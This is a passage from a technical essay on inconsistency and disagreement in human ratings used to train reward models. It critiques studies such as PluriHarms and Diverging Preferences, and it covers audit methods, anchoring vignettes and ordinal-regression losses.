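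The rater who scored "Hello" may have chosen all three scores deliberately. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater scored answers from up to four models, so a 10 could mean the dullest of four greetings and a 100 the friendliest. In later turns, raters saw two answers from the same model together. If the two were identical, what looks like a repeat was two copies shown on one screen. Four of the nine exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of 50, which could mean that the rater left the slider in the middle.

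If raters used the slider to show which answer on the screen they liked best, their scores were sensible comparisons. A reward model trained by regression would still misinterpret them, because it would treat the 10 and the 100 as measurements of the greeting itself. Converting the scores into comparisons would keep real preferences that excluding them as non-attitudes would discard.

### Similar requests, different harm scores

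The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of a 100. Raters placed everything else between those two examples according to their own values.

Each rater saw each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on similar prompts. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of scores, and 240 of these (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points. They judged three of the prompt pairs to be the same request in different words, and on these, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to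 a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap between the scores can be correct. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. A rater who scored the second 20 points higher agreed with the researchers, but that gap still counts as one of the 240 inconsistencies. Percentages in an appendix imply that about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the expected direction. Excluding those gaps lowers the inconsistency rate from 36% to about 20%. Only 31 scores were clearly in the wrong direction, such as a 100 for a description of children tormenting a cat and a 6 for a more graphic version.

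It is also debatable whether two prompts make the same request. In one supposedly equivalent pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other has no such reassurance. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar reassurance, that the user wanted to avoid the risks, as a reason for a lower harm score. A single researcher made these judgments, and with only seven pairs, one doubtful decision affects a large part of the result.

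### Whether inconsistent raters underestimate harm

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistency biases ratings in one direction. To test this, they had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of the rater's scores picked at random

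They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing ones. The half of raters with higher ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

This ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose raters see a mild, a borderline and a serious prompt about privacy, and another three about self-harm. One rater rates by severity and gives a 10, a 50 and a 90 in both themes. Another gives every privacy prompt a 20 and every self-harm prompt a 90. The first rater's ratio is 1.25, which is worse than random, and the second's is 0. The first rater gets the worse ratio despite distinguishing between the prompts, when the second may have noticed only the topic. This problem is likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues wrote milder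 and more harmful versions of the same requests to create their prompts.

The link with lower harm scores could therefore arise even if no rater misread anything. Strict raters may score almost everything about self-harm near 100, which leaves little variation within the theme, while more lenient raters may score a worried question lower than a dangerous one. Random clicking is a less likely explanation because it pulls a rater's average towards 50. If careful raters averaged 60, someone who clicked entirely at random would average only 10 points lower.

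The lenient raters might also be people with different values. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education gave lower harm scores, while people with more experience of toxic behavior online gave higher ones. But these traits don't explain the link between leniency and inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted a rater's ratio. PluriHarms doesn't record how raters read the scale, so researchers can't use it to show that the lenient ones misread it. Some raters might have taken a high number to mean that harm was likely, and others that it would be severe if it happened.

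Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Filtering out the inconsistent raters therefore changes the majority verdict on 11.3% of prompts. They report 18.6%, which seems to come from adding the two counts together. Similarly, the 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6.

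Removing raters would change some verdicts even if the raters were chosen at random. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will disagree about it 48% of the time, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts removing half the raters at random changes, so we can't tell whether inconsistency matters. They also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering would improve one.

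### Inattention and averaging

Inattention is a simpler explanation for conflicting scores than a missing preference. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies depend on content and wording, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently. But they give no separate figures for those raters, and someone can pass every check and still click through a greeting without thinking. People also have the least reason to pay attention to greetings, so the many conflicts over them fit inattention at least as well as a missing preference.

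For training, it makes little difference whether a rater had no preference or didn't look, because neither rating contains information about the answer. The remedies differ, because shorter shifts might help a tired rater but won't help one who has no opinion about an answer such as "Hi there!"

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that averaging many ratings won't remove every inconsistency, because some are systematic. In their data, 22.2% of raters gave the two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences largely averaged out, leaving means of 48.2 and 49.3. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and a larger panel would presumably have found much the same gap.

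The reactor gap is an error only if both requests are equally harmful. Raters may have thought that someone who wants to "rapidly increase reactivity" is planning sabotage, while someone who wants more power output could be a reckless engineer. In that case, both scores were sensible.

A more technical objection is that developers could handle all this with better statistical models of rater noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that a single noise term would treat different kinds of cases the same way. In their view, if a rater prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on the rating as a weak preference, but if the rater has no preference at all, developers should drop the rating. This is a good argument for keeping the classes separate, though their study of the 44 cases shows how hard it is to tell them apart.

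### Raters who contradict one another

Disagreement between raters is much easier to find than repeated ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers, and the researchers counted a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

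Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and judged why the raters had disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
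| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, raters also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

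Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on inferring raters' reasons from the answers. When raters disagree about a long answer that contains a mistake, some may dislike long answers and others may have spotted the mistake. Raters may also disagree about length because they interpret "better" differently. Two raters might both enjoy detailed answers, but one thinks "better" includes being quick to read, and the other thinks it refers only to the content.

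The amount of disagreement doesn't show its cause either. Suppose every pair has one answer that most raters prefer, and each of four raters independently has a 12% chance of choosing the other one. The raters will disagree on 40% of pairs, about the rate in MultiPref, whether that 12% comes entirely from careless clicks or entirely from minority tastes.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested were about as confident when raters had diverged over a pair of answers as when they had agreed. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority votes in MultiPref and tested it on new pairs. On average, the model gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning when raters had agreed and 80% when they had diverged. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident overall but still barely distinguished between the two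 groups. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident when raters had diverged (72%, against 75% when they had agreed, with majority-vote training).

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap between rewards was a sign that raters disagreed. If it were, a pair they disagreed on would usually have a smaller gap than a pair they agreed on. With the Bradley–Terry models, this happened 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Models that predict a range of rewards for each answer did better, at 55% to 65%.

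In theory, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote should learn a gap of zero when raters are evenly split, but it has to generalize from other pairs. If longer answers usually win, it will probably give a long answer a clear lead even on a pair where length divided the raters. These models were also fairly small and predicted individual raters' choices correctly only 65% to 68% of the time, so part of the failure may be that they were poor at predicting preferences in general. However, two larger public reward models also failed to beat chance at identifying contested pairs in MultiPref, scoring 49% and 40%.

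### Consistent raters and the word "helpful"

Repeated ratings can't reveal that a rater understands the question in an unintended way if they understand it that way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about the word "helpful", which one rater might take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could give the same scores every time and still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

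Suppose a user writes that their father has just lost his job and asks what to do. Answer A explains in detail how unemployment benefits work. Answer B is short and kind, and ends by suggesting two phone calls to make today. Ten raters compare the answers, and all agree that A is more informative and that B is more supportive and more actionable. Six of them take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A. Three take it to mean supportive, one takes it to mean actionable, and these four choose B.

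Training with the Bradley–Terry loss gives A a score 0.4 higher than B's. If the developer meant "actionable", this ranking is backwards, and all ten raters would have chosen B if they had known that was the meaning. The raters agree about both answers and would make the same choices again next week, so filtering out inconsistent raters would remove none of them.

There is some evidence that people attach different meanings to such words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the 1,500 replies PRISM participants gave when asked to describe how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, but some of them wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. The paper also cites an international project on AI in education in which people broadly agreed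 that accessibility was important, but participants from Nigeria took it to mean the quality of the output, while those from Japan and Germany took it to mean personalization. Neither study looked at how people fill in a rating form, so neither shows how often these differences affect ratings.

The same six-to-four vote could also have come from taste or error. Perhaps all ten raters understood "helpful" as the developer did, and six like more detail. Or perhaps A gives the wrong deadline for claiming benefits, and only four raters noticed. If tastes differ, the chatbot could adapt its answers to each user. If raters interpreted the question differently, the developer should reword it. If A contains an error, the developer should side with the four who noticed it. Asking the same raters again wouldn't show which case it is, because people with firm tastes or fixed interpretations will repeat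 their choices, and the six who missed the wrong deadline will probably miss it again.

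## Detecting a mismatch and collecting ratings that avoid it

To learn what raters mean by a choice, a developer can change the rating form, ask raters to explain their choices, or have everyone score the same examples. These methods work on a small sample, so the developer can use them before paying for a full dataset.

### An audit of two formats

An audit can test whether scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices record the same judgment if it includes repeated judgments in the same format, which Bansal and colleagues' experiment lacked.

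For each rater, the team randomly assigns pairs of answers to one of two arms. In the repeat arm, the rater judges each pair twice in the same format, using scores for half of the pairs and choices for the other half. In the switch arm, the rater judges each pair once in each format, starting with scores for half of the pairs. The software randomizes which answer appears first each time. The rater does at least a week of ordinary work between the two judgments. The team then converts the scores into verdicts and counts how often the two verdicts on a pair differ. If they differ on 30% of repeated pairs and 40% of switched pairs, changing the format adds an estimated 10 percentage points.

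The delay matters because raters remember recent answers. Repeating a remembered click is easier than translating it into two scores, so an audit done in one afternoon would exaggerate the effect of the format. But raters also learn between sessions. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people annotated the same texts twice, and researchers then interviewed five of them about changes in their interpretation, speed and confidence. If both arms have the same delay, learning should add about the same disagreement to each.

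The repeats have to cover both formats. Suppose each rater has a definite verdict on every pair, but misreports it 10% of the time when choosing and 30% of the time when scoring. Repeated choices will then differ on 18% of pairs, repeated scores on 42%, and a choice and a score on 34%. A team that repeated only the choices would attribute the extra 16 points of disagreement between formats to a difference in meaning, when scoring is just noisier. The excess over the average of the two repeat rates, 30%, is only 4 points.

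That excess has a simple formula. For one rater and one pair, let p be the chance of choosing A in the first format and q the chance in the second. If the two judgments are independent, then

disagreement when switching − average disagreement on repeats = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

An excess of 10 points therefore means the format typically changes a rater's chance of choosing A by about 32 points, since 0.32² is about 0.1. But a format that raised the chance from 60% to 70% on every pair would add only one point of disagreement, and the team would probably miss it in the audit. To catch a shift like this, the team should also compare how often raters favor, for example, the longer answer in each format.

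The number of pairs needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two disagreement rates and m is their average. The 1.96 allows a false alarm in one audit out of 20, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the audit would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For 40% and 30%, n is 356. For 35% and 30% it is 1,377, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

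These figures assume that every pair comes from a different rater. If each rater supplies k pairs, the team should multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how much more alike one rater's results are than those of different raters. With 20 pairs per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each arm needs about 695 pairs from 35 raters. This figure is cautious because the same people work in both arms, so a careless rater raises the disagreement rate in both. Judging 695 pairs twice in each of two arms takes 2,780 judgments, about 0.2% of the number of comparisons Meta collected for *Llama 2*.

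Reiter and colleagues ran a larger version of this audit on AI annotators. They found that repeating a single design would miss most of the uncertainty in the share of tweets the models labeled offensive. The margin of error was plus or minus 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone, 1.6 after adding variation between repeated runs, and 11.1 after also adding variation between task designs. The models' stated confidence didn't reveal the problem, because it tracked agreement with their own repeated labels more closely than agreement with human labels.

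The audit detects judgments that depend on the format, but it can't show which format records them correctly. It also misses any misunderstanding that raters bring to both formats, such as an unintended reading of "helpful".

### Asking raters what an option meant

Cognitive interviews can find that kind of misunderstanding. A rater works through a few tasks aloud, and an interviewer asks how they understood the question and the options. The interviewer might ask what "slightly better" meant for a particular pair, what would have made the rater click "better" instead, and whether they wanted an option that wasn't there. The team then compares the answers with the assumptions behind its training objective. If a rater says they clicked "slightly better" because they couldn't check the code, they were reporting doubt, but the objective will treat the click as a small difference in quality.

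*EmpathiSEr* (2025) describes how researchers interviewed six practitioners in this way while developing a questionnaire about empathy in software engineering. The participants explained each statement in their own words, commented on the response options and rated themselves aloud. The researchers then removed the statements that most participants found hard to interpret or relate to.

Six interviews are usually enough to find common problems. If 20% of raters misread an option, the chance that at least one of six interviewees misreads it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If 5% of raters misread it, the chance is 26%. Interviews also can't show how often a problem affects the ratings, and they miss habits that raters don't notice in themselves, such as preferring an answer because it came second. *EmpathiSEr* warns that the method yields little when people respond automatically, as experienced raters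 may.

It is best to interview raters separately, before they discuss the task with one another. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) used cognitive interviewing in annotators' weekly meetings, and some annotators said that hearing their colleagues think aloud changed how they approached the labels. This is useful training, but once a group has agreed on a definition, the team can no longer find out how each person would have read it alone, or whether earlier labels followed a different reading.

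Written explanations are a cheaper substitute for interviews. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study design in which people label social media posts for harm, write at least 50 words about each one, and rate how relevant their identity or experience felt to the post. The control group answers detailed questions about identity only after all the labeling, so that the questions can't influence the labels. Researchers get a written reason for every item, but they can't ask follow-up questions, and having to justify a label may change the label a person chooses.

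### Comparing raters who agree overall

Interviews suggest where raters might differ, and a test for differential item functioning can check whether they do. The term comes from educational testing, where it describes a question that equally able students have unequal chances of answering correctly. For ratings, the test compares raters who agree on an answer's overall quality to find any category they still use differently.

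Suppose two groups of raters give each answer an overall score and tick a box if it "follows the instructions". The first group ticks the box more often, but it may have received better answers. A team can check this by comparing answers with the same overall score. Among answers that got a 4, the first group ticks the box 80% of the time and the second group 50%. If the gap is similar at 2 and 3, the groups probably interpret "follows the instructions" differently. The second group may also require answers to follow instructions that the user only implied.

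Statistical models do this matching for many raters and questions at once. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the many-facet Rasch model,

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

where P(k) is the probability of choosing category k. On the right, θ is the level of the quality in the thing being rated, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater and τ is the threshold between the two categories. If the right side is 0.5, a rater choosing between these two categories picks the higher one 62% of the time. A rater who is one unit more severe picks it 38% of the time. Severity has the same effect on every question, so it isn't differential item functioning. To find that, the model needs an extra term for each combination of rater and question. If the term is far from zero, the rater treats that question differently from what their general severity predicts.

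Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten questions, ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide, and compared their ratings with a scale built from human ones. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were generally slower to agree that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude from examples that the models read the severe questions more literally than people do and the "hate speech" label more broadly. Adjusting for severity alone would not fix this, because the models err in opposite directions on different questions.

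The same model can reveal rating categories that don't work. The threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than the threshold for "agree". If it is lower, "agree" is never the most likely response, at any level of hatefulness. Sachdeva and Boudol found such reversals in the AI ratings for dehumanization, violence and genocide, even though the AI models agreed well with one another on violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect). So high agreement between raters doesn't show that they use every category as intended. A reversal can also arise when raters rarely need the category in between, so it isn't always a sign of misunderstanding.

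A team can start with a much simpler check by counting which categories each rater uses. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), researchers noticed that an AI annotator had used only three of five labels in 50 judgments, while the two human annotators had used four and five. They replaced the AI with a person. Agreement on the five labels rose, but agreement on a yes-or-no version fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Looking only at the yes-or-no version would have made the AI seem the better annotator.

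All these models need raters whose work overlaps. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analyzed scores that 15 people gave to news summaries for OpenAI, and found some raters consistently lenient and others mostly severe. They could tell because most raters had scored many summaries of the same article and some summaries had several raters. If one group scores answers that nobody else scores, its low scores could come from strict raters or bad answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters for review, but this rule flags someone even when every rater is fine, so a team should also look at how large the differences between raters are.

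Differential item functioning reveals a word or category that some raters use differently from others. It misses a reading that all raters share, even if the developer meant something else. It can also miss a group that interprets every question differently, because then the overall score used for matching has shifted too. A real difference between groups isn't necessarily a mismatch, because people who agree on overall quality may honestly disagree about whether an answer followed the instructions. The team therefore has to interview raters from both groups.

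### Fixed examples as a common scale

Anchoring vignettes show more directly how strictly each person uses a scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then asked the same question about invented people described in short vignettes. All the invented people lacked clean water, but one had joined a campaign that was about to win an election, while another couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Since everyone read the same descriptions, differences in their ratings reflect how they use the scale.

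The surveys covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. The Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of power. When King and colleagues recoded each answer by where it fell among that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans came out as having more say. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated their own say below that of the man who suffered in silence.

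The same method works for chatbot answers. Suppose a developer prepares a poor, a middling and a good example, and every rater scores them from 1 to 7 along with their usual work. One rater scores answer A and another scores answer B:

| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Poor example | 3 | 1 |
| Middling example | 6 | 3 |
| Good example | 7 | 6 |
| Answer being judged | A: 5 | B: 4 |
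| Recoded | 3 | 5 |

An answer's recoded value is 1 if the rater scored it below the poor example, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the poor and middling examples, and so on up to 7 if above the good one. Answer A had the higher raw score, but the first rater placed it below the middling example. The second rater placed answer B above that example, so B has the higher recoded value.

The recoded values show only an order, so a developer who trains on them by regression is again assuming equal steps. King and colleagues also describe a version that sets one example at 0 and another at 1 and assumes that each rater stretches the scale evenly. With the poor and good examples as those points, A comes to (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5 and B to (4 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.6. If the assumption held, the middling example would come to the same value for both raters, but it comes to 0.75 for the first and 0.4 for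 the second, so the recoding is safer here.

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale the same way for the examples as for the actual items. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees each example as having the same level of the same quality, apart from random error.

Response consistency is easier to achieve with AI answers than in surveys. Survey respondents may judge themselves more strictly than a stranger in a vignette, but an AI developer can hide the calibration examples among ordinary tasks. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested response consistency in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. People described and rated their own health, and later rated vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. A team could run a similar check by showing raters the same example once as ordinary work and once as a labeled calibration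 item, then comparing the scores.

Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to meet for AI answers. If raters interpret "helpful" differently, they will see different levels of helpfulness in the same example, and the recoding will go wrong. Vignettes therefore correct for differences in raters' thresholds, but not in how they interpret the question. If raters rank the examples in different orders, they may be interpreting "helpful" differently. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* reports that in a survey of 846 people in Sydney, 86% ordered three health vignettes as expected, 12.6% gave some of them equal ratings and only 1.4% put them in the wrong order.

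The right order is weak evidence, however, because people can agree on the order of the examples and still see different distances between them. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested both assumptions more strictly with older people at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Average ratings followed the expected order almost everywhere, but both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't use the vignettes to correct those comparisons. Vignette equivalence did hold within some countries. This suggests that a developer's fixed examples will work better within one trained team than across teams from different countries.

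Examples can also fail because raters can't judge them. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had AI judges score answers known to be right or wrong, to set the two ends of a five-point scale. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. When they saw it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The researchers used 4.90 and 1.60 to define their scale, but had the judges rate the experimental answers without seeing the correct ones. This makes the ends of the scale clearer but response consistency harder to assume. If the researchers rescaled scores linearly, a typical right answer rated this way would score only 70% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top.

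### Changing the form

Once a team knows which option causes a mismatch, it can change the form. The simplest improvement is to label every point on a scale, which Toepoel and Dillman found in experiments removes some effects of layout. King and colleagues agree that labels help but say they are often not enough. The labels also have to describe the quantity that the developer plans to train on. The harm scale in *Activating the Annotator* runs from "not harmful" through "likely not harmful", "ambiguous" and "likely harmful" to "clearly harmful". These labels mostly express how sure the rater is, so a mild insult and a death threat could both be "clearly harmful". A developer who fits a regression to these ratings as if they measured how much harm a post does would misinterpret them, even though every point has a label.

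A scale can also have more points than raters can use. In the human ratings behind Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison, the question about genocide originally had five response options. The scale's developers merged them into two after finding that the thresholds between them didn't work.

Asking about one quality at a time gives raters less room to weigh several qualities differently. The same project split hate speech into separate questions about things like respect, insult and violence. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) reports that the combined scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels. That is good evidence that the scores are precise, but it doesn't show that they measure what the developer means by hate speech.

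Asking the questions separately also changes the answers in ways that are hard to predict. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, putting the questions on separate screens raised the share of tweets labeled offensive. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same change lowered that share from 40.0% to about 34% or 35%, depending on the order of the questions. A team that splits a question partway through a project should not assume that the old and new labels are comparable.

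A "can't tell" button keeps guesses out of the data. Suppose ten raters compare two medical answers, and only four know enough to judge. Three of the four choose B and one chooses A. If the other six must choose and pick A because it sounds more confident, A wins by seven votes to three, and the Bradley–Terry loss sets its reward 0.85 above B's. If they can click "can't tell" and the developer drops those clicks, B wins by three to one and its reward is 1.1 higher than A's. The button should be separate from the one for a tie. Its main drawback is that raters may use it to avoid work, so a team should check whether some people click it far more often than others on the same pairs.

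Letting raters select every answer they find reasonable captures a different kind of doubt. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one such rating per item was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item that forced raters to pick a single answer. Collecting a third as many ratings may cut costs by less than two thirds, because selecting every reasonable answer can take longer than picking one, and the comparison assumed that raters made no errors.

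Developers can also tell raters how they will use the ratings. This should help people who would otherwise have to guess whether to report their own taste or teach the system a rule, but the evidence is thin. Researchers studying ambiguous video told annotators about the project's aims and said that disagreement was expected, hoping to get more varied labels, but their paper, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), lists this effect among its assumptions. Raters who know the purpose may also exaggerate to influence the system. To check, a team can explain the purpose to a random half of its raters and compare their labels with the rest.

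### Calibration, cost and validity

Calibration examples show raters how the developer would score particular answers. They are meant to change how raters use the scale, whereas anchoring vignettes measure how people already use it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that large testing companies calibrate their essay scorers intensively, and that some research has found few large differences in how severely those scorers grade. They expect more trouble in AI projects, where raters are often temporary and less well trained.

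Raters may still disagree often after a short training session. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 people scored Korean answers from 1 to 5 after 30 minutes of training with examples. They also had a rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5. Two raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more than one point 17.1% of the time. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced disagreement.

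Many projects test raters before hiring them, but these tests often don't measure how raters interpret the rating scale. *HREF* (2024) accepted only people who correctly judged at least nine of ten pairs of responses that were easy to tell apart. This removes people who can't or won't do the task, but two raters with opposite ideas of what "slightly better" means would both pass.

The greater risk is that calibration leads raters to agree on the wrong standard. Suppose every example the developer scored 5 is long and cites sources. Raters may learn to give long answers with sources a 5, and agreement will rise. But if users want quick, accurate replies, the scores have become less valid. The developer can't detect this by measuring agreement, because the raters share the mistake.

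To check calibrated ratings, a team needs evidence from outside the calibration session. For coding questions, it can test whether the highly rated programs run. For advice, it can ask the people who requested the advice whether it helped. The team can also have a few uncalibrated raters judge the same answers, then interview raters about the pairs on which the two groups differ. The uncalibrated raters aren't necessarily right, but if calibration has reversed a verdict, the team should be able to explain why.

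Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, note that vignettes lengthen surveys and burden respondents, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that high-quality scoring systems are expensive to design and manage. A team with little money should probably begin by counting which categories each rater uses and interviewing half a dozen raters, since both take days rather than months. The cross-format audit requires 2,780 judgments and is worth doing when a developer plans to combine scores with comparisons or change the form during a project. With King and colleagues' statistical method, a survey can give vignettes to only a random sample of respondents, but a developer who wants to correct each rater's scores individually still needs every rater to score the examples.

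## Correcting for scale use inside the reward model

A developer who has already collected a dataset can't change the rating form. They can still change the training objective so that the reward model estimates raters' thresholds from their ratings instead of assuming them. Statisticians developed methods of this kind for surveys and exams, and researchers have begun to build them into reward models.

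### Learning the thresholds from the grades

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all need someone to decide in advance what number to assign to "much better". Ordinal regression estimates this from the data. It treats the reward difference between two answers as a hidden quantity that each rater perceives with some random error. Thresholds divide the possible differences into intervals, and the rater chooses the grade whose interval contains the perceived difference. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together.

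Afsharrad and colleagues use grades from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better), with 0 for a tie. That takes six thresholds. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the ordered-logit model gives

P(grade k) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

where the two thresholds are the ends of the interval for grade k. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1, and the bottom grade has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0.

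Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and d is 1. The chance that a rater calls A slightly better is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or 24.5%. The full set of probabilities is:

| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 11.9% |
| A better | 25.8% |
| A slightly better | 24.5% |
| Tie | 19.5% |
| B slightly better | 10.7% |
| B better | 5.8% |
| B much better | 1.8% |

The loss for each rating is −ln P of the grade that the rater clicked. If every rater calls the answer without the misspelling "slightly better", this loss is smallest at a gap of 1, the middle of the interval for that grade. Plain Bradley–Terry would keep widening the gap. If nine of ten raters favor A and all ten click "slightly better", the best gap is 0.8, the same as with Apple's soft labels. If all ten click "much better", the best gap is 5.1, the same as with Meta's margin of 3. For the top grade, ordinal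 regression has the same loss as Meta's method, except that it learns the margin. For the weaker grades, the upper threshold also stops the gap from growing too wide.

If raters seldom click "much better" even on pairs where nearly all of them choose the same answer, the outer thresholds move outwards, and a "much better" click then indicates a larger gap between the answers. The model can also use the pairs whose grades average to zero, which Nvidia dropped. But it measures every gap relative to the raters' random error, and like Bradley–Terry, it assumes that this error is as large when they judge a misspelling as when they judge an unfamiliar medical question.

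### Results on the HelpSteer data

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with this loss and with the older ones. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The ordered-logit column shows results for their symmetric version, which places "A much better" and "B much better" equally far from zero.

| Data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordered logit |
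|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral-7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Ordered logit did best in three of the six rows, the scaled loss in both Mistral rows, and soft labels in one Zephyr row. On average, ordered logit leads the scaled loss by just under two points and the other two methods by three to five. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it had the best total in four of six cases. The advantage is modest, and each figure comes from a single training run.

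To test the thresholds, Afsharrad and colleagues had the model predict the grade of 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs. It was exactly right on 29.7% and within one level on 72.5%. For comparison, they trained models with the older losses, froze them, and fitted thresholds to the resulting reward differences. None of these got more than 16.1% exactly right or 48.7% within one level. The researchers conclude that the thresholds have to be learned during training and can't be added afterwards.

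The comparison is probably unfair to the older losses. In Nvidia's data, about 22% of pairs averaged to a tie and another 33% to "slightly better" for one of the answers. If the test pairs were similar, always predicting a tie would have been exactly right on about 22% and within one level on about 55%, which beats every frozen model. Thresholds that do worse than that are badly fitted, probably because the researchers fitted them on pairs the frozen models had already seen in training. With the margin loss, 77.8% of predictions were within one level on those pairs, against 48.7% on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on held-back pairs would have been fairer. The ordered-logit model beats always predicting a tie, so it has learned something about how strongly raters prefer one answer.

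### Smaller errors or smaller rewards

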